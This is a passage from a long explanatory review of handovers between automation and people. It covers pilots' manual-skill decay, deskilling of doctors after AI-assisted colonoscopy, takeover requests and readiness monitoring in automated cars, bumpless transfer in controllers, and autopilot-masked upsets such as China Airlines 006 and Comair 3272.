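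Pilots may not notice the decline either. An article from the Flight Safety Foundation describes a study of 30 US airline pilots that used data from manoeuvres they had flown without a briefing. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, who attribute the study to Gillen, the pilots overrated their skills and performed below certification standards. Airlines that rely on pilots to ask for more practice might therefore provide it too late.

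### Doctors who search with AI

The best-known evidence from medicine comes from studies of AI in colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. The doctor steers the camera throughout and decides what to remove, so switching the AI off is not a handover from an autonomous machine. These studies can only show whether help with searching makes doctors worse at searching alone.

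Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI in late 2021, the date of each examination determined whether the doctors used it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

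#### Lost skill or a busier clinic?

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead.

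Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera. Those times would be one way to check whether the doctors were rushing.

Detection with the AI on was 25.3 percent, also somewhat lower than before the AI arrived, though this difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload would explain a fall on days with and without the AI. The same pattern would also appear if doctors searched less carefully and the AI made up part of the loss.

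In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) preferred to call the change "skill reallocation". Doctors who trust the AI to spot growths may pay more attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. This can do harm only when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

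#### Later studies

The closest follow-up is a Norwegian study that shares an author, Yuichi Mori, with the Polish one. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors, who worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

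| Norwegian doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI. The less experienced doctors did better while they had it, but none of that gain remained after adjustment for differences between patients. A modest loss is still possible, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a final rate between about 23 and 31 percent. Three of the less experienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

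Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and might have recovered if they had stopped altogether. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline among doctors in Japan, who also alternated between working with and without AI. That study lasted three years and included 4,712 patients after matching. In that time, doctors may have improved through ordinary experience, which could hide a loss.

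The Japanese researchers' *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) says that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, participants and methods to allow definitive conclusions. That seems right. The Polish result is a reason to test how well doctors perform without AI, but it is weak evidence that AI made them worse.

### People who never learned the skill

The pilot studies do not show the simple decline between generations that Bainbridge's argument might suggest. In Haslbeck's first experiment, the younger pilots flew more precisely than captains 20 years older. But the younger pilots had learned to fly manually at flight school and were landing an aircraft every couple of days, so they were not the untrained successors Bainbridge had in mind.

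All 16 pilots in the NASA study had also received considerable training in flying without an autopilot or flight director. Casner and colleagues warned that their reassuring result on hand-flying might not hold if future pilots received less of it. The Air France 447 copilots come closer to Bainbridge's prediction, since they had never learned to fly manually at high altitude. An industry can therefore maintain one skill through training while nobody learns another that the automation always handles.

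Medical writers have begun to use the term "never-skilling" for failing to learn a skill in the first place. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes this from losing a skill and from "mis-skilling", which is learning a skill wrongly by uncritically accepting an AI's mistakes. A doctor who learned to search for growths by waiting for a box to appear on the screen might never learn to search systematically on their own.

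There is a little evidence against this fear. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) is a retrospective study of six doctors' independent work. Those who had first trained with AI scored better on quality measures, but with so few people, one or two talented trainees could account for the difference. The Norwegian study cannot settle the matter, because even its less experienced participants had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before it began.

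Surgery has a similar problem. Trainees who learn mainly on keyhole and robotic operations get less practice at open surgery, which they may suddenly need if a patient bleeds and the robot has to be removed. Surgeons who trained before robots can fall back on that training, as Bainbridge's first operators could. Counting open operations would show how much practice trainees have had, but a hospital would need to test the trainees to find out whether they could take over.

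### Do drivers lose skill too?

Someone who lets a car drive itself to work for three years might become a worse driver, but short takeover experiments cannot show whether this happens. To measure skill loss, researchers would have to test new owners' manual driving, test it again after months or years of use, and compare the results with those of similar people who had kept driving by hand. Testing experienced users only once would not be enough, because people who buy automated cars may have driven differently from the start.

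Car drivers' skills may fade less than those of long-haul pilots. Today's systems for private cars work only in some conditions or require supervision, so most owners still park, turn at junctions and drive through towns themselves, which keeps their basic steering and braking in practice. They get little practice at swerving around an obstacle at 120 km/h, but most people who drive manually rarely practise that either. Haslbeck and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment with real cars by Duncan, Williams and Brown, who concluded that even experienced motorists don't necessarily have adequate skills just because they once mastered them. A study of automation would therefore need to separate the skills drivers lose through automation from those they never had or had already lost.

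### Which remedies work?

#### Manual work on the job

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Haslbeck and Hoermann similarly propose that long-haul airline pilots also fly short-haul routes or move between the fleets more often. Given their results, this would probably improve precision. But they did not assign some pilots to extra practice and compare them with others, and they measured how accurately pilots flew an approach, not how they coped when the autopilot disconnected unexpectedly.

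The kind of practice matters too. In the NASA survey, 11 of the 16 pilots sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but only two also switched off the flight director. A pilot who follows the flight director's bars practises the hand movements but doesn't have to work out from the instruments what to do. Hand-flying also provides little practice at navigation or diagnosis if the route computer stays on. Casner and colleagues recommend practising those skills separately, possibly on desktop simulators.

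Nobody has established how often pilots need to practise. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, estimates it with a standard forgetting curve, R(t) = R(0)e^(−λt), where R is the level of skill after t months without practice and λ is the rate of forgetting. Leonidov uses a 30 percent decline in thinking skills over four months, which makes λ about 0.09 per month. Skill would then fall to 80 percent of its original level, the minimum Leonidov accepts, after two and a half months. But the 30 percent figure has no good basis. Leonidov attributes it to Casner and colleagues, who tested their pilots only once and so could not have measured a decline over time.

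#### Simulator sessions

All the pilots in Haslbeck's first experiment had four simulator sessions a year, yet a quarter of the captains flew outside the licensing limits. Four sessions a year evidently do not guarantee precise flying, though the captains' most recent sessions had focused on other skills.

The surgical simulations give better evidence that rehearsal can improve a takeover itself. The Dresden teams responded faster in an unannounced test months after their training, though they faced the same emergency each time. The result supports rehearsing a known emergency, such as getting a robot away from a patient whose heart has stopped. It is weaker evidence that training helps in an emergency the team has never practised, and Bainbridge had already pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault.

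#### Less predictable training

The experiments with surprised pilots suggested that predictable training can raise test scores without preparing people for real emergencies. In the 2014 NASA study, seven of the 16 pilots said that they sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline training, but they coped with the instrument failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines practise only a few familiar failures.

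Varying the fault, the timing and the messages is a sensible response, but these results show only that the usual training falls short. Leonidov cites the experiment by Landman and colleagues on surprise among the evidence that scenario-based training works, but that experiment did not compare types of training. It shows why pilots might need varied scenarios, not whether such training helps. A proper test would give two groups equal simulator time, one with predictable exercises and one with varied ones, and then surprise both with a failure neither had seen.

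#### Periods without AI

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule regular work or simulation with the AI off, and record doctors' performance with and without it separately. In another letter published alongside theirs, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend similar sessions for trainees.

The Polish centres already had days without AI, and detection fell on those days. Turning the AI off from time to time may therefore not be enough. But the Japanese doctors also worked both with and without AI, and their unaided detection held up. Neither arrangement gave doctors deliberate practice with feedback on what they had missed. Recording detection rates with and without AI separately would at least let a hospital notice a decline that a combined average could hide.

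### What regulators ask of pilots

Regulators mostly encourage manual flying and leave the amount to airlines. According to Leonidov, EASA recommended in 2013 that airlines include manual flying in every pilot's recurrent training and encourage it on ordinary flights where possible. The US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines in 2017 to let pilots disconnect the autopilot as often as is safe and practical. Training in preventing and recovering from upsets, such as stalls, has been mandatory since 2019.

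Leonidov argues that regular checks do not ensure that pilots get enough practice flying by hand. Pilots may fly by hand only briefly during a larger exercise, and the rules do not require practice more often than the annual check. A pilot could pass and then hardly fly by hand for months.

Accident figures cannot show how much skill loss matters. Leonidov counted 73 cases between 2010 and 2024 in which airliners went out of control. Reports on 41 of them cited poor manual flying, late recognition of the problem or wrong control inputs. Lost skill can cause these errors, but so can surprise, confusion or never having learned the skill. The Air France 447 crash would clearly fit this category, although fading skill was probably not its main cause.

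Outside the airlines, the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, a US safety group, warned on 16 November 2026 that reliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skill can contribute to crashes in which pilots fly into the ground. The group estimates that about 40 such crashes happen in a typical year and that roughly half are fatal (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*). More than three-quarters happen in daylight. The group recommends regular hand-flying, recurrent training and knowing how to disconnect the autopilot quickly.

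Masson (2024), in *CFIT and Overreliance on Automation, by GAJSC*, passed on a similar warning two years earlier, and the Arizona Pilots Association's *Overreliance on Automation* describes a November 2025 campaign about accidents in which pilots lost control. Walsh's figures do not include the number of crashes that involved lost skill, and some of the dangers the group describes are silent failures. For example, an autopilot can hold its altitude while ice builds up on the wings, and regular hand-flying will not help a pilot who does not notice the ice.

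## What should the machine tell the person, and when?

The machine should get the person's attention through more than one sense and say plainly that they have to take control. If there is time, it should also explain why and help them decide what to do, preferably before asking them to take over. In an emergency, a simple alarm gets a faster response, and an explanation can hinder the person.

A takeover request therefore has up to four parts, shown here for a car approaching roadworks.

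| Part of the message | Example |
|---|---|
| Getting attention | A sound and a vibrating seat |
| Saying that control must pass | "Take over driving" |
| Saying why | "Right lane closed ahead" |
| Showing what to do next | An arrow to the left lane, with the car approaching in that lane highlighted |

### Getting attention

A driver reading a book can miss a light on the dashboard, but a sound or a vibrating seat reaches them wherever they are looking. In experiments that compared the two directly, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took control 1.41 seconds sooner after an audible request than after a purely visual one. Vibration had the same advantage. Each figure comes from five or fewer studies, and the statistical model of all 129 studies suggests smaller effects. For a driver looking at a screen in an urgent situation, it predicts a takeover time of 2.66 seconds without sound,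 2.15 seconds with it, and 1.80 seconds with both sound and vibration.

Average response times leave out the requests that drivers miss. Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, tested visual requests to take control on 29 drivers who were typing place names or searching for shapes on a tablet. The requests appeared either on a head-up display, which projects information onto the windscreen, or on a screen beside the steering wheel. Drivers who responded were only 0.19 seconds faster with the head-up display, but they missed 3 of 116 requests on it, compared with 15 of 116 on the screen beside the wheel. The missed requests matter much more than the difference in speed, because a driver who misses one depends entirely on the car's fallback.

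Combining two signals helps even when neither is a sound. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (Chu, Lo and Huang, 2026) reports a simulator experiment with 40 people, whose takeover times averaged 2.50 seconds with a visual signal, 2.55 with a vibrating seat and 2.13 with both. Half the participants wore earplugs and headphones playing white noise, which made no significant difference. The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect, and people who have been deaf for years may respond differently from students wearing earplugs.

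Extra signals can also irritate people. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found annoyance grew with the number of senses involved, especially when vibration was the third. Drivers may switch off alarms that annoy them. Alarms can also compete with each other, as they did on Air France 447.

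#### How much difference does an alert make?

Researchers who later reviewed 51 studies linked takeover alerts to 64.7 percent shorter takeover times, and head-up displays to 14.8 percent shorter times, compared with conditions without each feature. These percentages come from a meta-regression, a method for finding patterns across studies while allowing for some of their other differences.

Alerts do seem to speed people up, but the 64.7 percent figure is probably too high. Cutting a three-second takeover by that much would save 1.9 seconds, more than three times the 0.58 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found when comparing conditions within the same experiment. A meta-regression may not fully correct for other differences between experiments with and without alerts. The later review also linked urgent requests to longer takeover times and heavy traffic to shorter ones, the opposite of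 what Zhang and colleagues found.

### One request or two?

A staged request starts with an early warning that needs no immediate action, and the request to take over follows later. Gundappa and colleagues describe an experiment by van der Heiden and others in which a sound came 20 seconds before the request. Drivers who heard it braked sooner after the request and had lower heart rates. In another experiment, an early sound led people to look at the road more and set aside their other task sooner.

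Drivers also seem to like having the explanation first. In research by Wiehr and others, they generally preferred a system that explained the problem 30 seconds before the critical point and asked them to take over 15 seconds before it. At 120 km/h, this means explaining the problem a kilometre ahead and making the request at 500 metres. A car's own sensors may not detect roadworks from that far away, so the car might need an up-to-date map or information from other vehicles. If a load falls from a lorry just ahead, the car has no time to give an early warning.

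#### How much time to leave

The best timing also depends on how long drivers need after their first input. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) concluded from the Delft experiment that takeovers were safest and most comfortable when drivers had about five to six seconds left after taking control. Drivers preferred a fairly constant margin, whatever the traffic or memory task. Under this approach, the car would give eight or nine seconds' warning to a driver it expects to take over in three seconds, and ten or eleven to a driver it expects to need five.

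However, every driver in Delft had the same seven-second time budget, so only those who took over within one or two seconds had five or six left. These drivers may have done better because they were more capable or alert. Researchers would need to vary the time budget to find out how much the remaining time itself helped.

Extra time and a countdown do not guarantee that drivers will look around before changing lanes or after taking over. In a second experiment, Gomaa and colleagues gave 37 drivers 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over, with a sound and a countdown. There was no hazard ahead, and some drivers waited until the time ran out. After taking over, drivers directed about 4 percent of their glances at the mirrors, compared with 7 to 8 percent when they had been driving manually all along. Giving them more time did not significantly change how often they checked the mirrors.

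### Giving a reason

An explanation is particularly useful when the person cannot see the problem. Gundappa and colleagues describe a drone that becomes unstable in strong winds at high altitude, with a mountain ahead. A controller who sees only the camera picture might fly higher to clear the mountain, taking the drone into even stronger wind when it needs to descend.

They tested explanations online with 400 people, who did not need experience with drones. Participants watched videos of a drone getting into difficulty, each ending with a ten-second request. They then had seven seconds to choose one of four directions to move the drone or one of two ways to land it. One group heard only beeps. Others also saw the relevant sensor readings highlighted, with or without a spoken reason.

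| Request | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Beeps only | 48.7% |
| Beep and highlighted readings | 51.3% |
| Beep, highlighted readings and a spoken reason | 57.3% |

People chose better when given the reason, but they still made the wrong choice more than 40 percent of the time. The researchers deliberately made the scenarios difficult, so the error rate and the size of the improvement may not apply to real drones. Participants also chose from a list, which does not test whether they can fly the aircraft.

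In 5 of the 20 scenarios, the added information tended to mislead people. When the request highlighted a damaged propeller or camera and an obstacle, many participants chose to land immediately. Another icon showed that landing was impossible there, but the request had not highlighted it. These participants understood the problem but didn't notice which solutions were available, so a better request would have pointed out both.

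#### When explanations slow people down

An explanation can delay a person's response if it arrives at the same time as the request to take over. In a 2015 experiment by Walch and others, described by Gundappa and colleagues, drivers took significantly longer to grab the steering wheel when an explanation accompanied the request. The researchers timed how quickly drivers grabbed the wheel, which did not require understanding the situation, so the explanation gave drivers more to process without helping them do it.

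Speech also takes time. In the drone experiment, a beep, a short pause and a full spoken sentence lasted four to six seconds, which would be most of a seven-second budget in a car. Shortening the sentence to a few words saved about a second but did not make people's decisions faster or more accurate. Highlighting each reading only when the voice mentioned it slowed them down. People who could see all the relevant readings from the start did not have to wait for the voice to reach the next one.

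### Showing what to do

A machine can describe the danger and let the person choose, or recommend an action. Chu and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated three-lane motorway, where roadworks blocked the middle lane and other cars were approaching on either side. One takeover request showed a picture of a car coming up from behind on the left or right. Another showed an arrow pointing to the safer lane. A plain red circle signalled only that drivers had to act. The seat vibrations varied in a similar way.

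Drivers reacted fastest to the plain signal, after 1.45 seconds on average, compared with 1.58 for the description and 1.61 for the instruction. But when the plain signal appeared together with vibration, they also manoeuvred most abruptly. Their peak acceleration, combining braking and steering, averaged 9.1 metres per second squared, compared with 8.1 with the instruction and 7.6 with the description. Drivers who knew where the other car was may have planned their manoeuvre before starting it. When there are several seconds to spare, a smoother lane change could be worth a slightly slower reaction.

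Zhang and colleagues also found that requests indicating the direction of a hazard did not shorten takeover times. They suggested that such requests might still improve what drivers do next, and the gentler manoeuvres are some evidence for that.

Instructions help less when they come in an unfamiliar form. When the only signal was a pattern of vibrations indicating which way to go, drivers took 2.94 seconds to begin steering, longer than with any other request. A vibration on the left could mean either "go left" or "danger on the left", and people had only a short training session to learn the patterns. A few months of use might make the patterns easier to understand, but a driver who rarely gets a request would have little chance to practise.

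Highlighting hazards on the windscreen has mixed effects too. *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a simulator study with 20 people, found that the effect on drivers' awareness depended on the traffic, the kind of object and where it was. The researchers also warn that too much information can distract or overwhelm a driver. On a busy street, a car that highlighted everything would leave the driver to work out which object mattered.

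Recommending an action is also risky, since the machine may be handing over control because it has assessed the situation wrongly. If its sensors have missed a car in the left lane, an arrow pointing left could cause a crash. The flight director on Air France 447 gave misleading instructions. When its assessment is uncertain, the machine should report what it has detected or that its sensors lack a clear view, and leave the choice of manoeuvre to the person.

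### Requests adapted to the driver

Drivers differ in how they divide their attention, so the same request may work for one and fail for another. Gomaa and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort their 29 participants into two groups by where they looked. The 14 in one group spent more time looking at the road and missed four requests. The other 15 looked at the road less and missed 14 requests, 12 of which appeared on the screen beside the wheel. When the second group responded, they were almost 0.4 seconds faster with the head-up display than with the screen, while the first group was equally fast with both.

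A car could use this to decide where to show a request, or show it in both places. However, the two groups were not clearly separate. Their silhouette score, which measures how distinct clusters are and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.22. The researchers also identified the groups after the experiment and did not build a system that recognised each type of driver and adapted the request, so they could not show that this would prevent missed requests.

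Gomaa and colleagues nevertheless suggest some rules, such as longer time budgets and head-up displays for non-hazardous takeovers in complex surroundings. They also suggest the lower screen for hazards in simpler surroundings, which is hard to reconcile with their results. Drivers in those surroundings responded about 0.75 seconds faster to the head-up display when the researchers counted each missed request as a seven-second response. Until somebody tests adaptive requests directly, a loud sound for everyone is a safer choice than a visual signal tailored to the driver's habits.

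### Can a machine tell whether somebody is ready?

To adapt a request, the machine has to estimate the driver's readiness. Some regulations already require cars to monitor drivers. A monitoring system can use several kinds of evidence:

- Cameras follow the eyes and head, and software works out how often the driver looks at the road.
- Images of the body show whether the driver is holding something, has turned around or is slumped in the seat.
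- A wristband or another sensor measures heart rate and sweating, which change with stress and effort.
- The car asks for a response, such as a touch on the wheel, and times it.

Software then combines these measurements into a score or a judgement of "ready" or "not ready". It learns to do this from examples that people have already labelled. *Driver-Net* (2025) describes a system that uses three cameras inside the car. Its developers recorded 30 drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds and selected 540 clips from each camera. Two experts watched the recordings and judged whether the driver was ready about two seconds after a takeover request.

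A system trained on experts' labels learns to agree with the experts, who may misjudge a driver who looks attentive but has not noticed the hazard. Its accuracy on those labels therefore does not show how well it predicts takeovers. Simpler checks, such as the hands-on-wheel detection that preceded the Autopilot crashes, have the same weakness.

#### What body signals reveal

In the Delft experiment, Liang and colleagues found that situation awareness mainly predicted drivers' first reactions, such as looking up. A camera that detects whether a driver is watching the road may therefore show little about how well the driver will cope with the traffic.

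In *When Context Dominates* (July 2026), Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues studied mental load and the type of hazard together. Thirty-eight drivers took over a simulated car when a pedestrian stepped into the road or a crashed vehicle blocked a lane. Before the takeover request, they were having a conversation, doing a memory task or doing nothing else.

The hazard affected how long the manoeuvre took much more than the driver's other task did. Drivers took about 15 seconds from their first input to deal with the pedestrian and 9 seconds to deal with the crash, and neither the conversation nor the memory task changed these times significantly. A readiness score based only on the driver would have missed the main influence on the manoeuvre's duration. But the pedestrian always came earlier in the experiment, so practice may explain some of the difference. The times also exclude any delay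 before the first input, so they cannot show whether busy drivers were slower to begin.

The body signals were hard to interpret. Heart rate variability, a common measure of mental effort, did not differ significantly between the tasks overall. Drivers had fewer bursts of sweating when they had something to do, and they rated the memory task as less demanding than just watching the car drive. Azimi and colleagues suggest that waiting for something to go wrong may itself be a strain, or that participants neglected their task to watch the road. A system that treated low arousal as readiness would have rated the busy drivers as more ready than the idle ones, although there was no evidence that they took over better.

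Azimi and colleagues compared average results under different conditions, but did not test whether a driver's readings before a request predicted how well that driver took over. Gomaa and colleagues found no significant effect of the surroundings, the driver's task or the time budget on brain activity. Sensors can also fail. Even in the laboratory, Azimi and colleagues lost wristband data from four drivers and brain recordings from nine.

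#### The cost of false alarms

Even an accurate estimate of readiness could produce mostly false warnings if most drivers are ready most of the time. Suppose that 5 percent of drivers are unready at a given moment, and that a system correctly identifies 90 percent of both ready and unready drivers. Out of 1,000 drivers, it would warn 45 of the 50 who are unready, but also 95 who are ready, so about two-thirds of its warnings would be false.

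The system could still be useful if it responded gently, perhaps by giving the driver a few more seconds. Shortening the time budget for anyone who seemed ready would be riskier, because the five drivers it missed would then have even less time.

### Who has control?

Pilots confirm aloud who is flying. American student pilots learn that the pilot giving up control says "you have the flight controls", and the other replies "I have the flight controls". The first pilot then repeats the first phrase and checks that the other is holding the controls. The reply shows that the second pilot has accepted control, and the repetition shows that the first pilot heard the reply. Surgical teams do something similar when they repeat aloud which robot arm is holding back bleeding.

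Without this exchange, two capable people can have different ideas about who is flying, as may have happened when one Air France 447 copilot took back control from the other without saying so. The same confusion can arise between a person and a machine.

| | Person thinks they have control | Person thinks the machine has control |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is controlling | Both may act, and their inputs can conflict | Normal automatic operation |
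| Machine has stopped controlling | Normal manual operation | Nobody is in control |

The bottom right-hand case is the most dangerous. It happened to the L-1011 crew near Miami, and apparently to the Tesla drivers who switched off the automatic steering without realising it. The car may have correctly recorded that the driver was in control, but the driver had not accepted control.

After asking the driver to take over, a car should keep driving until the driver deliberately accepts, and then confirm that it has stopped driving. In the experiments by Gomaa and colleagues, drivers accepted control by pressing a red button on the steering wheel. But in the test with the countdown, the car stopped driving itself when the time ran out, whether or not anyone had pressed the button. A driver still absorbed in another task would then have been responsible for a car they did not know they were driving.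 If the driver does not accept, the car needs a fallback it can carry out by itself.

A driver should be able to take control easily, but not by accident. A single bump of the wheel should not be enough, but a driver who is clearly steering around an obstacle should not also have to press a button, which some of the drivers in Delft forgot to do. The car could accept either a button press or sustained steering and braking, and confirm the change with a sound and a clear display. A button press shows only that the driver noticed the request, so when there is time, the car could wait until the driver has their hands on the wheel and has looked at the road before handing over control.

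## Should control pass at once or gradually?

Authority should pass at one clear moment, so that there is no doubt whether the person or the machine is in charge. The physical work of steering or balancing can pass more slowly if there is time, because a machine that lets go all at once may leave the person facing a force they did not know it was resisting.

Bumpless transfer solves one part of the problem, the jump in the command at the moment of the switch.

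### How bumpless transfer works

Many automatic controllers follow a rule that, in simplified form, is

u = K·e + I

Here u is the command the controller sends, and e is the error, the gap between where the process should be and where it is. K sets how strongly the controller reacts to the error. I is a correction that builds up while the error persists and lets the controller hold a steady command after the error is gone.

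Suppose an autopilot is keeping an aircraft's wings level by turning the control wheel. An engine on the right is weak, so the aircraft tends to roll to the right. It is now banked 1° to the right, so e = 1. If K = 2 and I = 10, the autopilot turns the wheel 2 × 1 + 10 = 12° to the left.

When the pilot switches to manual, the manual command starts at the autopilot's last output, 12° left, and the pilot adjusts it from there. Instrumentation Tools' *What is Bumpless Transfer?* gives the same rule for industrial controllers. If the pilot then turns the wheel to 14° left, the bank shrinks to 0.5°.

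Switching back to the autopilot takes more care. If the autopilot resumed with its old value of I, its command would be 2 × 0.5 + 10 = 11°, and the wheel would jump 3°, from 14° to 11°. The controller avoids this by setting I to the manual command minus K·e, which is 14 − 1 = 13. Its first command is then 1 + 13 = 14°, where the pilot left the wheel.

Greg McMillan, answering a reader's question for the International Society of Automation (ISA), cites the same equation from the society's dictionary. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes industrial controllers that automatically work backwards from the manual command to find the matching value of I.

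### Why a smooth signal is not enough

In the example, the autopilot turns the wheel to compensate for the weak engine. Suppose this takes 12° of left wheel. How fast the aircraft rolls depends on the difference between the wheel's actual angle and the angle needed for balance. While the autopilot holds the wheel at 12° left, that difference is zero, and the pilot sees an aircraft flying normally. If the wheel then returns to the centre, the aircraft starts rolling as if someone had suddenly turned the wheel of a balanced aircraft 12° to the right.

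Bumpless transfer prevents a jump at handover only while the command stays at its last value. A computer can hold its last output, but on some aircraft the autopilot moves the wheel with a motor. When the motor disengages, the wheel moves unless a pilot is holding it. A pilot who takes hold of a wheel turned to 12° may not know why it is there and may centre it.

A frozen command also becomes wrong if conditions change. When an aircraft slows, its control surfaces have less effect, so balancing the same uneven engine thrust requires turning the control wheel further. The thrust setting on Air France 447 froze smoothly too, at a value too low for level flight.

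A machine may reach the limit of the correction it can apply. If an autopilot can turn the wheel by no more than 23° and countering a disturbance takes 30°, the 7° shortfall will let the aircraft roll while the autopilot is still on. A pilot who then disconnects it has to apply the full 30° in an aircraft that is already rolling.

### Autopilots that masked a growing problem

#### China Airlines 006

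On 19 February 1985, a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles was cruising at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power. The autopilot could counter the uneven thrust with the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft, but not with the rudder, which a pilot would normally use.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the flight recorder to reconstruct what followed. Its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) shows how far the control wheel had turned before the aircraft visibly tilted.

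| Time before the autopilot disconnected | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes 20 seconds | 7° left | 2° left |
| 1 minute 40 seconds | About 20° left | 3° left |
| 1 minute 7 seconds | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 52 seconds | At the limit | Level |
| 17 seconds | 22° left | 23° right |
| 0 seconds | 20° left | 64° right |

For more than a minute, the wheel kept turning further while the aircraft stayed almost level. The aircraft's heading drifted by only about 4° in nearly three minutes. The wheel was the clearest sign of trouble, but the captain did not have his hands on it and did not regularly check it. He was concentrating on the falling airspeed.

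The captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. Over the next three or four seconds the control wheel returned to the centre, and the 747 rolled onto its back and fell more than 10,000 feet in about half a minute. The crew, now in cloud, believed their attitude instruments had failed. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

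Losing the autopilot's 20° of left wheel made things worse, but the aircraft was already far out of balance by then. The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It wrote that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control.

The captain's training manual gave a better method, which was to adjust the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred and only then disconnect the autopilot. In the terms of the example, this brings d close to zero before the autopilot disconnects. It takes some time, but the captain had more than three minutes.

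#### Comair 3272

On 9 January 1997, Comair 3272, an Embraer EMB-120 twin-propeller airliner, was approaching Detroit on autopilot with 29 people on board. A thin layer of rough ice had formed on the wings, possibly too thin for the pilots to notice. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998), the aircraft began a left turn, and when the bank reached about 23° the autopilot started turning the control wheel back to the right, but the bank kept steepening.

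The autopilot disconnected 14 seconds later. In less than two seconds the wheel swung from 18° right to 19° left, and the aircraft went from a 45° bank to about 140°, nearly upside down. The pilots reacted within a second but could not recover, and everyone on board died.

The autopilot had worked as designed. The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) inadequate standards and procedures for flying in ice, and also criticised the crew for accepting a low speed in those conditions. FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT* lists six earlier incidents, between 1989 and 1995, in which ice on the same type of aircraft led to a loss of speed and a sudden roll.

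Simulator tests after the accident indicated that the pilots could have kept control by reducing the angle of attack at any time up to disconnection. But they had little to prompt them to do so, because until about eight seconds before the upset, the wheel had moved no more than 10° and the bank had not passed 30°, only slightly more than in a normal turn.

A later incident involving the same type of aircraft ended better. The pilots of Westair flight 7233 felt a shudder and disconnected the autopilot themselves, before the aircraft had reached an unusual attitude. The worst rolling began about four seconds later, when they already had their hands on the controls. The aircraft dropped 600 feet below its assigned altitude, but they regained control. The comparison is imperfect because the Westair crew said they had also switched on the wing de-icing equipment. Still, both autopilots disengaged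 abruptly, but the Westair pilots chose when it happened, and the problem had developed less by then.

#### Handing over before the imbalance grows

A slower release would probably not have saved Comair 3272 by itself, since the autopilot was already failing to stop the roll. To involve pilots sooner, the NTSB recommended that crews of propeller-driven airliners switch off the autopilot whenever they turned on the anti-ice systems, so that they would feel the wheel getting heavier. A pilot resting a hand on the wheel with the autopilot engaged would have felt it move but not the growing force, because the autopilot was carrying the load.

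Flying an entire icy approach by hand adds to the crew's work at a busy time. The NTSB's other proposal avoids this. An alarm would sound whenever the aircraft banked or pitched further than the autopilot would normally command, because this means the autopilot is losing control of the aircraft. Bainbridge had suggested something similar for industrial plants, where automatic controllers would monitor whatever they were controlling for unusual movements.

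A machine can also be designed to hand back control early. AIN's *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing* (2009) describes an FAA order requiring such a device on the Mitsubishi MU-2, another propeller aircraft. When the aircraft lost speed, its autopilot could keep raising the nose until the aircraft stalled. The device disconnects the autopilot while the pilot can still prevent the stall. AIN asked why other aircraft did not need the same device.

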